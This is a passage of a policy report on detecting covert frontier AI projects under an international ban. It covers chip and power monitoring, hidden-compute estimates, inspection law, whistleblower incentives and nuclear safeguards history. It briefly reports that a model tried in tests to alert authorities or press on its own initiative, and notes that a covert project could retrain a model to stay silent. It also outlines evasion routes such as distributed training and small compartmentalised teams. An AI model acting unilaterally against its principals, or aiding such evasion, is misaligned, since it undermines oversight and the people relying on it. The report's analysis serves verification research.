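|---|---|---|
| Factory and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Usable now, weaker for chips already sold |
| Satellite and thermal images | Buildings with the cooling of a data centre | Usable now, mainly above 10 MW |
| Power records | Large, constant loads | Usable now if utilities cooperate |
| Inspections | Chips, serial numbers and logs | Usable now with a lead and a legal right to enter |
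| Network taps and power sensors | Whether declared jobs match what the chips did | Perhaps months to build, longer to install and test |
| New security features in chips | Signed records of each computation | Several years |

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion even under pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can split training between many sites with little loss of efficiency. Their plan needs a neutral data centre that rival states build and guard together. It would run compliance tests on each side's secret data without revealing that data to the other.

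Baker and colleagues are similarly hopeful about the long run, but they expect violators could get around both the external devices and the chip features until researchers make substantial progress. They would use satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, because a determined government could defeat either on its own. Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, could start much sooner.

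They also point out that a violator will cheat on whichever of the four claims is checked least well. If inspectors would catch 99% of cheating on declared chips but only 30% of hidden clusters, a sensible violator hides a cluster, and the 99% detection rate does little good. Extra checks on each claim do still help. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that a secret project has to get past every check every time, because a single failure exposes it.

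People disagree about whether verification is ready. MIRI thinks political will is a bigger obstacle than physical impossibility. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* agrees, but describes the sceptics' main worry, that countries would refuse any system that might leak trade secrets. Much of the disagreement is about how much intrusion states would accept. Inspectors with full access to a data centre could learn a lot today, but checks that keep a company's models and data secret mostly depend on equipment that still has to be built and tested. In 2026 IFP, a US think tank, was still recommending that the government build a first "fully verifiable data center".

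### How many chips would escape?

A researcher on MIRI's Technical Governance Team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under the team's proposed agreement, but says that nobody knows. The table converts this range and some other estimates into training time, assuming that each chip runs at half its peak speed, that all of them work on a single run, and that none breaks down.

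| Hidden H100-equivalents | Where the number comes from | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Low end of MIRI's guess | 23 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | Top of the range of hidden sites that Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out | 2.3 days | 4 months |
| 500,000 | High end of MIRI's guess | 11 hours | 23 days |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI's median for chips smuggled to China | 8.5 hours | 18 days |
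| 1.5 million | AI Futures Project's median for a secret Chinese project | 4 hours | 8 days |

These times are probably too short, since hidden chips would be scattered over many places and would exchange data slowly. A developer would also need computing power for experiments before the main run. But even if everything took ten times as long, the low end of MIRI's guess would allow a 10^25 run in under eight months, so monitoring chips can't be relied on to prevent a run of that size. Monitoring would stop a covert project from keeping up with today's frontier if the low end is right, but might not if the high end is.

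Chip smuggling under export controls provides a rough check on these guesses. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute. Fewer chips should be smuggled under an international ban, because China would help enforce it and inspectors could visit Chinese data centres. The estimate still makes the high end of MIRI's range look realistic.

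The largest estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its writers call it a recommendation, not a prediction. The project estimates that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of a follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*. This 80% interval assumes that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of the violation. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. One of the project's researchers stresses that the median of 1.5 million does not account for the chance of detection, and the post says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects.

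Timing explains part of the gap between MIRI and the AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project's earlier *Compute Forecast*, part of AI 2027, projected that the world's stock would reach 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. If inspectors always miss 0.5%, they would miss about 100,000 of today's 20 million chips, but 500,000 of 100 million. Once a ban is in force and new chips are tracked, however, the hidden stock should shrink as chips wear out. MIRI knows of no good estimate of how quickly they do.

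Some chips could also escape detection because the rules don't cover them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concedes that the original proposal paid too little attention to training spread over many places.

### Most alarms would be false

In May 2021, police in the West Midlands of England raided an industrial unit that they believed was a cannabis farm because it had extra wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected a lot of heat. Instead, they found that the signs came from about 100 computers mining bitcoin with stolen electricity.

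A search for hidden AI clusters would make this kind of mistake often, simply because hidden clusters are rare. Suppose there are 10,000 buildings that could hold a medium-sized cluster, and 10 of them do. A screening method based on images flags 90% of the hidden clusters and only 2% of the innocent buildings, which would be very good performance. It flags 9 hidden clusters and about 200 innocent buildings. The probability that a flagged building really holds a cluster is

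9 / (9 + 200) ≈ 4%

so about 22 of every 23 alarms are false. If only one building in the 10,000 had a hidden cluster, the figure would fall below 0.5%. The better a ban works, the less an alarm means.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose investigators examine the power records of the 209 flagged buildings, and this check is as accurate as the first. About 8 hidden clusters and 4 innocent buildings would remain flagged, so two in three flagged buildings would contain a cluster. But the heat and power checks would often make the same mistakes, because a cryptocurrency mine resembles a data centre in both the heat it gives off and the electricity it uses. Sales records or a tip from an employee would add more, because their errors have little to do with heat or power.

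### Enough for an inspection, not for a conviction

An inspectorate could reasonably visit all 209 buildings. Inspectors would find 9 hidden clusters, and most owners would lose a day's work. No prosecutor could charge all 209 owners on the same evidence. Even the 12 left after the second check include 4 who are innocent, and a two-in-three chance of guilt falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

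US law already sets a lower standard for inspections than for criminal searches. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that housing inspectors need a warrant if the occupant refuses entry, but can get one on general grounds, such as the age of the buildings in an area, without evidence against a particular home. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), it allowed similar warrants for workplace safety inspections. An AI inspectorate could probably get warrants for buildings that its screening had flagged, provided it applied the same published criteria to everyone. A search for evidence of a crime normally requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding that evidence in that place, so an alarm that is right 4% of the time would not be enough.

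Taking these images might require a warrant. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court let the Environmental Protection Agency photograph a chemical plant from the air without one, though it suggested that more advanced surveillance, such as by satellite, might need one. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court required a warrant to point a thermal camera at a private home. A warehouse has less protection than a home, so thermal images of one are probably lawful without a warrant, but the Court has not ruled on this.

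When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectorate first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, then demand more intrusive checks, and in an extreme case have the chips switched off while it investigates. They also mention partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to discourage a state from committing many small violations that are each hard to prove. States could agree to such penalties among themselves, but a court could not give a researcher a partial prison sentence because it was only partly sure that she was guilty.

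A conviction would depend mostly on what inspectors found inside the data centre. If the offence is running an undeclared cluster, the chips and their serial numbers provide most of the proof. If the offence is exceeding a compute limit, prosecutors also need job logs or saved copies of the model to show how much computing went into one run. Hashes can show that nobody has changed these files since the run. Since 2017 the US federal rules of evidence have let an expert certify a copied file by its hash, so a witness usually doesn't have to testify that the copy is genuine.

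The systems that best protect trade secrets would give inspectors only a yes or a no. In court, a defendant could fairly object that they can't challenge the evidence behind a "no". The operator and the inspectorate would need to agree in advance on when a court may see the underlying data.

Refusing an inspection should be a separate offence, because it would be much easier to prove than illegal training. Prosecutors would need to show only that the inspectors had a right to enter and that the owner knowingly kept them out. The penalty would have to be close to that for an illegal training run, or anyone with a hidden cluster would choose to refuse. This would be harsh on an innocent owner with other reasons for keeping strangers out, so owners should be able to ask a judge for a ruling within hours.

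Chips and power meters also can't show who knew what. In the two-data-centre example, they could establish the combined total, but not whether the engineer knew it or the chief executive had approved the run.

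## How would covert research by people be found?

A team that only wants to invent a better training method may not need a large data centre. MIRI cites a study which found that about two thirds of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models took less computing power than 16 H100s provide. At $30,000 each, 16 chips cost about $480,000. They fit in two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, a five-hundredth of the size at which the satellite test succeeded. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the owner would not have to declare them.

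*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, the study adds up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and notes the hardware. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, used eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100.

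The two-thirds figure is weaker than it sounds, because only 23 of the 36 entries include a hardware estimate and none of those dates from 2024. Of the 23, 15 or 16, depending on rounding, stay within 16 H100s. Total compute is better documented. Of the 36 innovations, 24 took less than 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about two weeks, but only one of the eight from 2024 did. Barnett also had to leave out unpublished failed experiments. He found that the compute used for a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding those that needed almost none. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

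Small experiments can also mislead the people who run them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated that the innovations of 2012 to 2023 increased the efficiency of small training runs by a factor of less than 100, whereas an earlier estimate for the same period was 22,000. They found that some methods, including the transformer, help more as training gets larger. A hidden team with 16 chips could therefore invent something important without knowing how good it was. To find out, it would need many more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to notice.

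### Inside declared organisations

MIRI's plan is meant to catch covert researchers when they scale up. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to give inspectors the code, and software would compare it with a whitelist of known methods. An unlisted method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research, even if nobody knew where. This would stop a covert team from using a large legal data centre to test its ideas. It would not affect a team with enough hidden chips of its own, and it might miss improvements in training data, which are harder to recognise than new code.

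Companies that used to build frontier models would need closer attention. MIRI imagines OpenAI as a company that only makes products from existing models, with a few American and Chinese auditors inside to confirm it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has similarly stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But an auditor at an AI company would have a harder job than a nuclear inspector, because engineers at a product company change code all day and the auditor would have to recognise the few changes that amount to research.

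Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods and favours automated ones for this task. An AI system would read a company's code and experiment logs and pass only suspected violations to inspectors, which would protect trade secrets. Somebody would still have to check that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Scher also suggests having at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that the company does no restricted research. He expects this to fail against a highly competent violator, but it takes little effort, and a company hiding such research would need at least five employees to lie.

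Inspectors could also interview researchers, with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular interviews, because an employer may block its staff from contacting the authorities. Regular interviews also protect informants, because a manager can't easily tell who reported something if everyone has to meet with an inspector.

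Polygraphs would add little. In 2003 the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 innocent people.

### How many people would governments have to watch?

A covert project outside the declared companies would still need specialists, so governments could look for it by keeping track of the people it might recruit. Officials would have reason to visit a researcher who leaves a well-paid job, stops publishing and names no new employer. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov concluded that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb partly because they had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

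Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the paper version of MIRI's draft, estimate the size of several groups:

| Group | Rough size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common belief in the field |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | 5,000 | Contributor lists for six models (2,708 names), rounded up for missing companies |
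| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | Company headcounts |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Course enrolments and users of AI platforms |

Scher's 2026 paper gives tens of thousands as a reasonable total number of people to watch. Watching fewer would be easier but would leave more research going. A MIRI researcher guesses that if the top 500 people stopped their research, algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its current rate, and calls this a gut estimate. Barnett cites a finding that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At a third of that pace, the compute needed would still fall 39-fold in ten years. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP could then match one that takes about 4 × 10^25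 today. Scher expects a criminal ban to reduce research effort much further, to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative too.

Nearly everyone under surveillance would be innocent. A government that tracked 30,000 researchers for decades would know where they worked and when they travelled, and could use that knowledge against critics as well as covert projects. Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, which investigated scientists for concealed links to China from 2018 to 2022, is a recent warning. Several prosecutions collapsed, including that of the MIT engineer Gang Chen, and the department ended the programme after complaints that it had cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent.

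US courts would also limit such tracking. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week of someone's phone location records. A government could instead ask researchers to accept monitoring as a condition of working on controlled topics, as it does with security clearances, but that would not cover people who had left the field.

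MIRI thinks leaders who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would accept very invasive checks. That is probably true, but people who don't share the fear have no reason to agree. Even those who do share it should worry that researchers who feel like suspects may be less willing to volunteer information.

### What insiders can reveal

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the best ways to find covert projects. An insider can also testify about who knew what, which hardware evidence can't show.

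Suppose n people know about a project, and each independently reports it with probability q in a given year. The probability that it stays secret for the year is

(1 − q)^n

If 200 people know about a covert project and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, the project has about a 13% chance of going unreported for one year and almost no chance of going unreported for five. If only ten people know, the chances are about 90% for one year and 60% for five. Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organisation small as a way to evade whistleblowers.

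The formula overstates a large project's risk of exposure because colleagues' decisions to report are not independent. Their employer selected them for loyalty, and they share the same fears and often the same beliefs. Suppose half of all projects are so tightly controlled that nobody ever reports, while in the other half each person has a 2% chance of reporting within a year. The average is still 1%, but a project with 200 insiders now has a 51% chance of lasting a year instead of 13%. Compartmentalisation also helps hide a project, because many employees may not know they are part of anything illegal. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, until a senior scientist defected.

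The authorities must also notice the report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Two people sent about 12,000 of them.

### Paying for information

The SEC pays people whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. After three insiders revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds, the bank settled for $415 million in 2016, and the three received $83 million.

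Scher reports that the SEC's whistleblower programme has paid more than $2 billion since 2010, but the annual amount varies widely. The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) puts it at $255 million in fiscal 2024. It fell to just over $60 million, for 48 people, in 2025. By August of fiscal 2026 it had risen to more than $88 million, according to Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*. An engineer deciding whether to risk her career therefore can't know how much she would be paid for her information.

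A share of the fine would be an especially uncertain reward in AI cases, because a covert laboratory may have spent its money on chips or belong to someone beyond the court's reach. In one 2025 case, the SEC credited a whistleblower with greatly advancing an investigation but paid nothing because it had collected nothing. An AI agency could instead promise a fixed sum, perhaps $5 million for evidence that leads inspectors to an illegal training run. That would be a third of the cost of the run in the two-data-centre example, and much cheaper than most of the equipment that inspectors would otherwise need. Large rewards attract false reports, so the agency would need enough technical staff to discard them quickly.

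### Leniency for the first to confess

The people who know most about a covert project are usually guilty of an offense themselves. Antitrust enforcers have long dealt with such witnesses, because price-fixing cartels also leave few traces outside the companies involved. Under a 1993 US Justice Department policy, the first company to report a cartel before an investigation starts escapes prosecution, and so do its employees who confess and cooperate. The policy excludes a company that coerced the others or clearly led the cartel.

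Applications rose from about one a year under the old policy to about one a month. In 2010 the department said that more than 90% of its cartel fines since 1996 came from cases in which a leniency applicant had helped. The economist Nathan Miller found that cartel discoveries rose after the 1993 change, then fell below their earlier level. This pattern is consistent with leniency first exposing existing cartels and then discouraging new ones, though the number of undetected cartels is unknown. Some companies also confess only when their cartel is already collapsing.

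Cartel members are rival companies, and each has reason to fear that another will confess first. A covert AI project may involve only one employer, so an AI law would have to offer leniency to individuals. The following table shows why. It assumes that an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that someone else will expose the project, and that she will be convicted if that happens or if she confesses without immunity.

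| Sentence | Expected prison time if she stays silent | If she confesses without leniency | If she confesses first with full immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 5 years | None |
| 20 years | 4 years | 20 years | None |

Suppose a covert researcher has a 20% chance of being exposed if she stays silent. Without leniency for confessing, silence reduces her expected prison time by 4 years when the sentence is 5 years and by 16 when it is 20, so a harsher law makes her less likely to come forward. With full immunity, a harsher law makes her more likely to confess, because confessing reduces her expected prison time by 1 year under the milder law and 4 under the harsher one. A partial discount may not be enough, since it must be more than 80% before confession becomes the better choice, however long the sentence is.

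This is a strong reason to keep penalties for junior staff low, or to promise them immunity that a prosecutor can't withdraw. The promise also has to be well known, because a technician who has heard only that the penalty is 20 years in prison will not call a lawyer to ask about exceptions. The SEC's whistleblower awards don't solve this problem. They don't protect anyone from prosecution, and in 2025 the agency reduced four of them because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

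### Whistleblower protection in late 2026

An innocent employee can still lose her job for reporting. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the United States has no single whistleblower law. Federal protection for private employees generally covers specific kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts. Someone who warned the government about a dangerous but legal AI experiment might have no protection. A ban would narrow this gap by making the experiment illegal.

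California's SB 53 protects some warnings about legal conduct, but only if they concern a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. It also covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. In the two-data-centre example, neither the engineer nor the technician would be likely to qualify.

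Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken the law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the act in October. Like S. 5493, Grassley's bill will lapse in January if Congress has not passed it. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act.

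Protection from dismissal may not be enough for people who own shares in their employer. Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign the no-criticism clause in OpenAI's exit papers, and the company backed down only after press coverage. MIRI's draft treaty would void such terms when they prevent someone from reporting a violation. It would also protect suppliers, contractors and relatives, and offer them asylum.

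### When AI systems do the research

MIRI argued for watching a few hundred or a few thousand experts on the assumption that humans do most of the research. Its post described AI systems as "not yet good enough to be driving progress" and conceded that verification would become harder if that changed. It has since changed in at least one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

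The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in each researcher's productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that capabilities come from better algorithms and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than overall progress does, perhaps two to three times. Algorithmic progress depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive (two squared to three squared). Cotra then allows for good ideas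 becoming harder to find and arrives at about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure.

If 20 people with AI assistance could do the work of 200, and each still had a 1% chance of reporting the project, its chance of staying secret for a year would rise from 13% to 82%. A covert team today probably couldn't replace that many people, because it would need a very capable model and many chips to run it. Still, whistleblowers and interviews become less useful as fewer people have to know about a project.

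AI systems could alert people to covert research. Anthropic reported in 2025 that in some tests its model Claude Opus 4 tried to contact the authorities or the press about serious wrongdoing. But a covert project would choose a model that kept quiet, or retrain one to do so, and every copy of that model would keep quiet too. More promisingly, companies that rent out AI models could scan customers' requests for signs of restricted research. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But users can disguise their requests, and nobody would scan the requests sent to a model running on hidden chips.

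Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, because a project would need only chips once AI systems could do the research unaided. The witnesses would then be the people who sold the chips, wired the building or repaired the cooling, few of whom would know what the machines were doing. A reward scheme designed only for AI researchers would miss them, so it should also pay, for example, an electrician who reports a warehouse that draws far more power than its owner can explain.

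## What does the enforcement of nuclear prohibitions show?

No government has yet tried to find or punish a covert AI project, so the closest evidence comes from other prohibited technologies. States have spent more than half a century trying to stop others from building nuclear weapons, and have prosecuted some of the people who helped with those weapons programs.

### Is 20 years the nuclear penalty?

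The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes the 20-year maximum in S. 5493 as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". That is wrong for the central nuclear offence. Section 2122 of *The Public Health and Welfare*, title 42 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to "knowingly participate in the development of" an atomic weapon, inside or outside the United States. Section 2272 sets the penalty at a fine of up to $2 million and at least 25 years in prison, five years more than the maximum in the AI bill.

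| Offence | Section | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly helping to develop, make or possess an atomic weapon | 42 U.S.C. 2122 and 2272(b) | 25 years to life |
| Wilfully joining, or knowingly supporting, the nuclear weapons programme of a "foreign terrorist power" | 18 U.S.C. 832(a) | Up to 20 years |
| Developing or possessing a radiological weapon | 18 U.S.C. 832(c) | Any number of years, or life |
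| Stealing nuclear material or moving it across a border without authority | 18 U.S.C. 831 | Up to 20 years, or life in some cases involving death or serious injury |
| Running a reactor or enrichment plant without a licence | 42 U.S.C. 2131 and 2272(a) | Up to 10 years, or life if the aim was to harm the US or help a foreign nation |
| Other wilful breaches of the Atomic Energy Act | 42 U.S.C. 2273(a) | Up to 2 years, or 20 with the same aim |

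The sponsors' figure does match the maximum penalty for some related offences. The best match is 18 USC 832, which covers people who help a designated terrorist organisation or a state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear programme. Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets the same maximum for trafficking in nuclear material.

A lower maximum penalty for AI offences is easy to defend, though. The main nuclear offence requires knowledge, whereas S. 5493 also punishes recklessness, and an atomic weapon is easier to recognise than prohibited AI development.

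Congress used to set lower penalties. The usual maximum sentence for the main nuclear offence was five years until 1969 and ten years until December 2004, although an offender who meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation could get life in prison.

Actual prison sentences have been much shorter than the current minimum. In 2010 prosecutors charged Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, a former Los Alamos physicist, with conspiring to develop a nuclear weapon for Venezuela. His Venezuelan contact was an undercover FBI agent. Mascheroni pleaded guilty to lesser charges, mainly passing on secret nuclear data, and a judge gave him five years. In 2017 a nuclear engineer, Allen Ho, got two years, out of a possible ten, for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese state company without permission. An AI prosecution would probably look more like Ho's case, since he was selling expertise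 and nobody accused him of building a bomb.

### What nuclear inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify the declaration through checks called safeguards.

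Most of the work is bookkeeping. For each plant, inspectors calculate

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 50, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 88, someone may have taken 2 kg, or the instruments may be slightly inaccurate. Inspectors also take samples, seal containers and install cameras.

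The IAEA uses 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the approximate amount needed for a first bomb. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error could hide up to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. A small percentage error in a power meter at a large data centre could likewise hide a large amount of computing. Nuclear inspectors deal with this problem by watching the material as well as counting it, which is a reason to prefer network taps to checks on totals such as power use.

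Accounting can show that declared material is missing. It can't find material that a country never declared.

### How Iraq hid a programme from inspectors

Iraq had joined the treaty in 1969. Twice a year, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where they saw two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), these took up little more than a quarter of the site. The press had speculated about secret work there, but the agency had no hard information.

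After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. One of its methods used huge electromagnets. The United States had used it during the Second World War but then dropped it as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. A covert AI project could similarly avoid controls on the newest chips by using many old ones.

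The programme stayed hidden for about nine years, until Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. Even then, according to a history by the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq's April 1991 declaration listed 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but omitted uranium processing plants elsewhere. In June, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots as inspectors tried to see equipment that the Iraqis were driving away. The inspectors' photographs helped the IAEA conclude that Iraq had an undeclared enrichment programme. That September, another team seized weapon design documents, and Iraqi officials kept the team in a Baghdad car park for four days.

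By October 1997 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of weapons material. But it warned in a report that "some uncertainty was inevitable" when inspectors try to prove that easily hidden things are absent. The warning was sensible, but it meant that Iraq could never fully clear itself. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded, partly because they believed Iraq had revived its weapons programmes. Their own investigators later found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme.

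Inspectors could never prove that a country has no hidden chips, either, so the members of an AI treaty would have to agree in advance on how much doubt they will tolerate.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA responded to Iraq by approving a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, in 1997. A country that accepts it reports much more of its nuclear industry, including research and development, imports and exports, according to a summary of the US General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998). Inspectors can also visit undeclared places at short notice, usually 24 hours, and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The accounting office worried that the IAEA had no long-term plan for the new system and might need more American money.

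Countries can refuse the protocol. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and 144 of them also had the protocol. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the agency had concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. It was still working towards that conclusion for another 63 that had accepted both agreements. These unfinished evaluations show how long it takes to become confident about a whole country, even with the right to inspect it, but they are not accusations against those states.

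The IAEA decides where to look by estimating how long a state would need to get weapons material by each route. It inspects the fastest routes most often, and counts a route as "near term" if it would take two years or less. An AI inspectorate could rank data centres the same way, but the times involved would be far shorter. A legal cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform 10^25 FLOP in just over two days, so annual or even monthly visits would be nearly useless there without permanent monitoring.

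### Iran and Syria

Iran began secret work in 1985 on centrifuges, the spinning machines that most countries now use to enrich uranium. The programme stayed hidden for about 17 years, until an exiled opposition group revealed a large underground enrichment site near Natanz in August 2002. In 2003 inspectors took swabs and found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran said the particles had arrived on imported equipment, and later tests largely supported this, pointing to Pakistan as the source.

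Syria started building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, and US intelligence said North Korea helped. An outer building hid the reactor's shape from satellites. Israel obtained photographs of the interior and bombed the site in September 2007, after roughly six years of secrecy. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the site had very likely been a reactor. In 2026 the European Union was still calling on Syria to resolve questions about its past nuclear activities.

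Routine inspections did not expose either of these programmes or Iraq's. They were more effective in North Korea, where samples taken in 1992 suggested that the country had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. Nobody can calculate a detection rate from these cases, because any undiscovered programmes are missing from them. The cases do support combining inspections with intelligence and informants, as most proposals for AI verification would.

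Inspectors can lose track of a nuclear programme after finding it. Iran stopped most cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. The agency's latest estimate, from that month, is that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. By the agency's measure, this would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) says that the agency no longer knows how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is, and does not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant is.

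### The Khan network

The particles that inspectors found in Iran had come through a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had not properly received the summons.

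Khan led Pakistan's enrichment programme and, from about 1987, helped supply other countries. Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts, North Korea received centrifuge technology, and Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant and got a warhead design. Khan's suppliers included European engineers he had known for decades, a workshop in South Africa and a factory in Malaysia.

American and British intelligence had been watching the network for several years, with help from an informant, Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer at the Malaysian factory. In October 2003 they had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya announced in December that it would give up its programme. The network had operated for about 16 years.

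| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Leader | Confessed on television in February 2004; pardoned the next day; about five years of house arrest; no trial |
| B. S. A. Tahir | Businessman who managed much of the Libyan deal | Four years of detention in Malaysia; no trial |
| Urs Tinner | Engineer and informant | 50 months, already served before his trial |
| Marco Tinner, his brother | Supplier | 41 months, already served |
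| Friedrich Tinner, their father | Engineer and supplier | 24 months, suspended |
| Gotthard Lerch | German engineer who arranged part of the Libyan plant | Five and a half years; left court free, with credit for time in custody |
| Gerhard Wisser | German engineer in South Africa who arranged the plant's piping | 18 years, all suspended; three years of house arrest; forfeited several million dollars |

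Swiss law allowed up to ten years in prison for the Tinners' offence, and Urs Tinner's sentence was 42% of that maximum. German law allowed up to 15 years in serious cases, and Lerch's sentence was 37% of that. Neither man returned to prison after his conviction. Under current US law, knowingly helping Libya to develop a bomb would carry a prison sentence of at least 25 years.

The sentences were light partly because of how governments had uncovered the network. The Tinners had worked with the CIA, and the Swiss government, under pressure from the United States, destroyed many of the files in their case. Switzerland said it did so to keep bomb designs from spreading, but critics suspected it was also protecting intelligence sources. Lerch's first trial collapsed in 2006 after a dispute over evidence that prosecutors had not shared. In South Africa, prosecutors dropped the charges against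 Johan Meyer, whose workshop had built the piping, and used him as a witness against Wisser.

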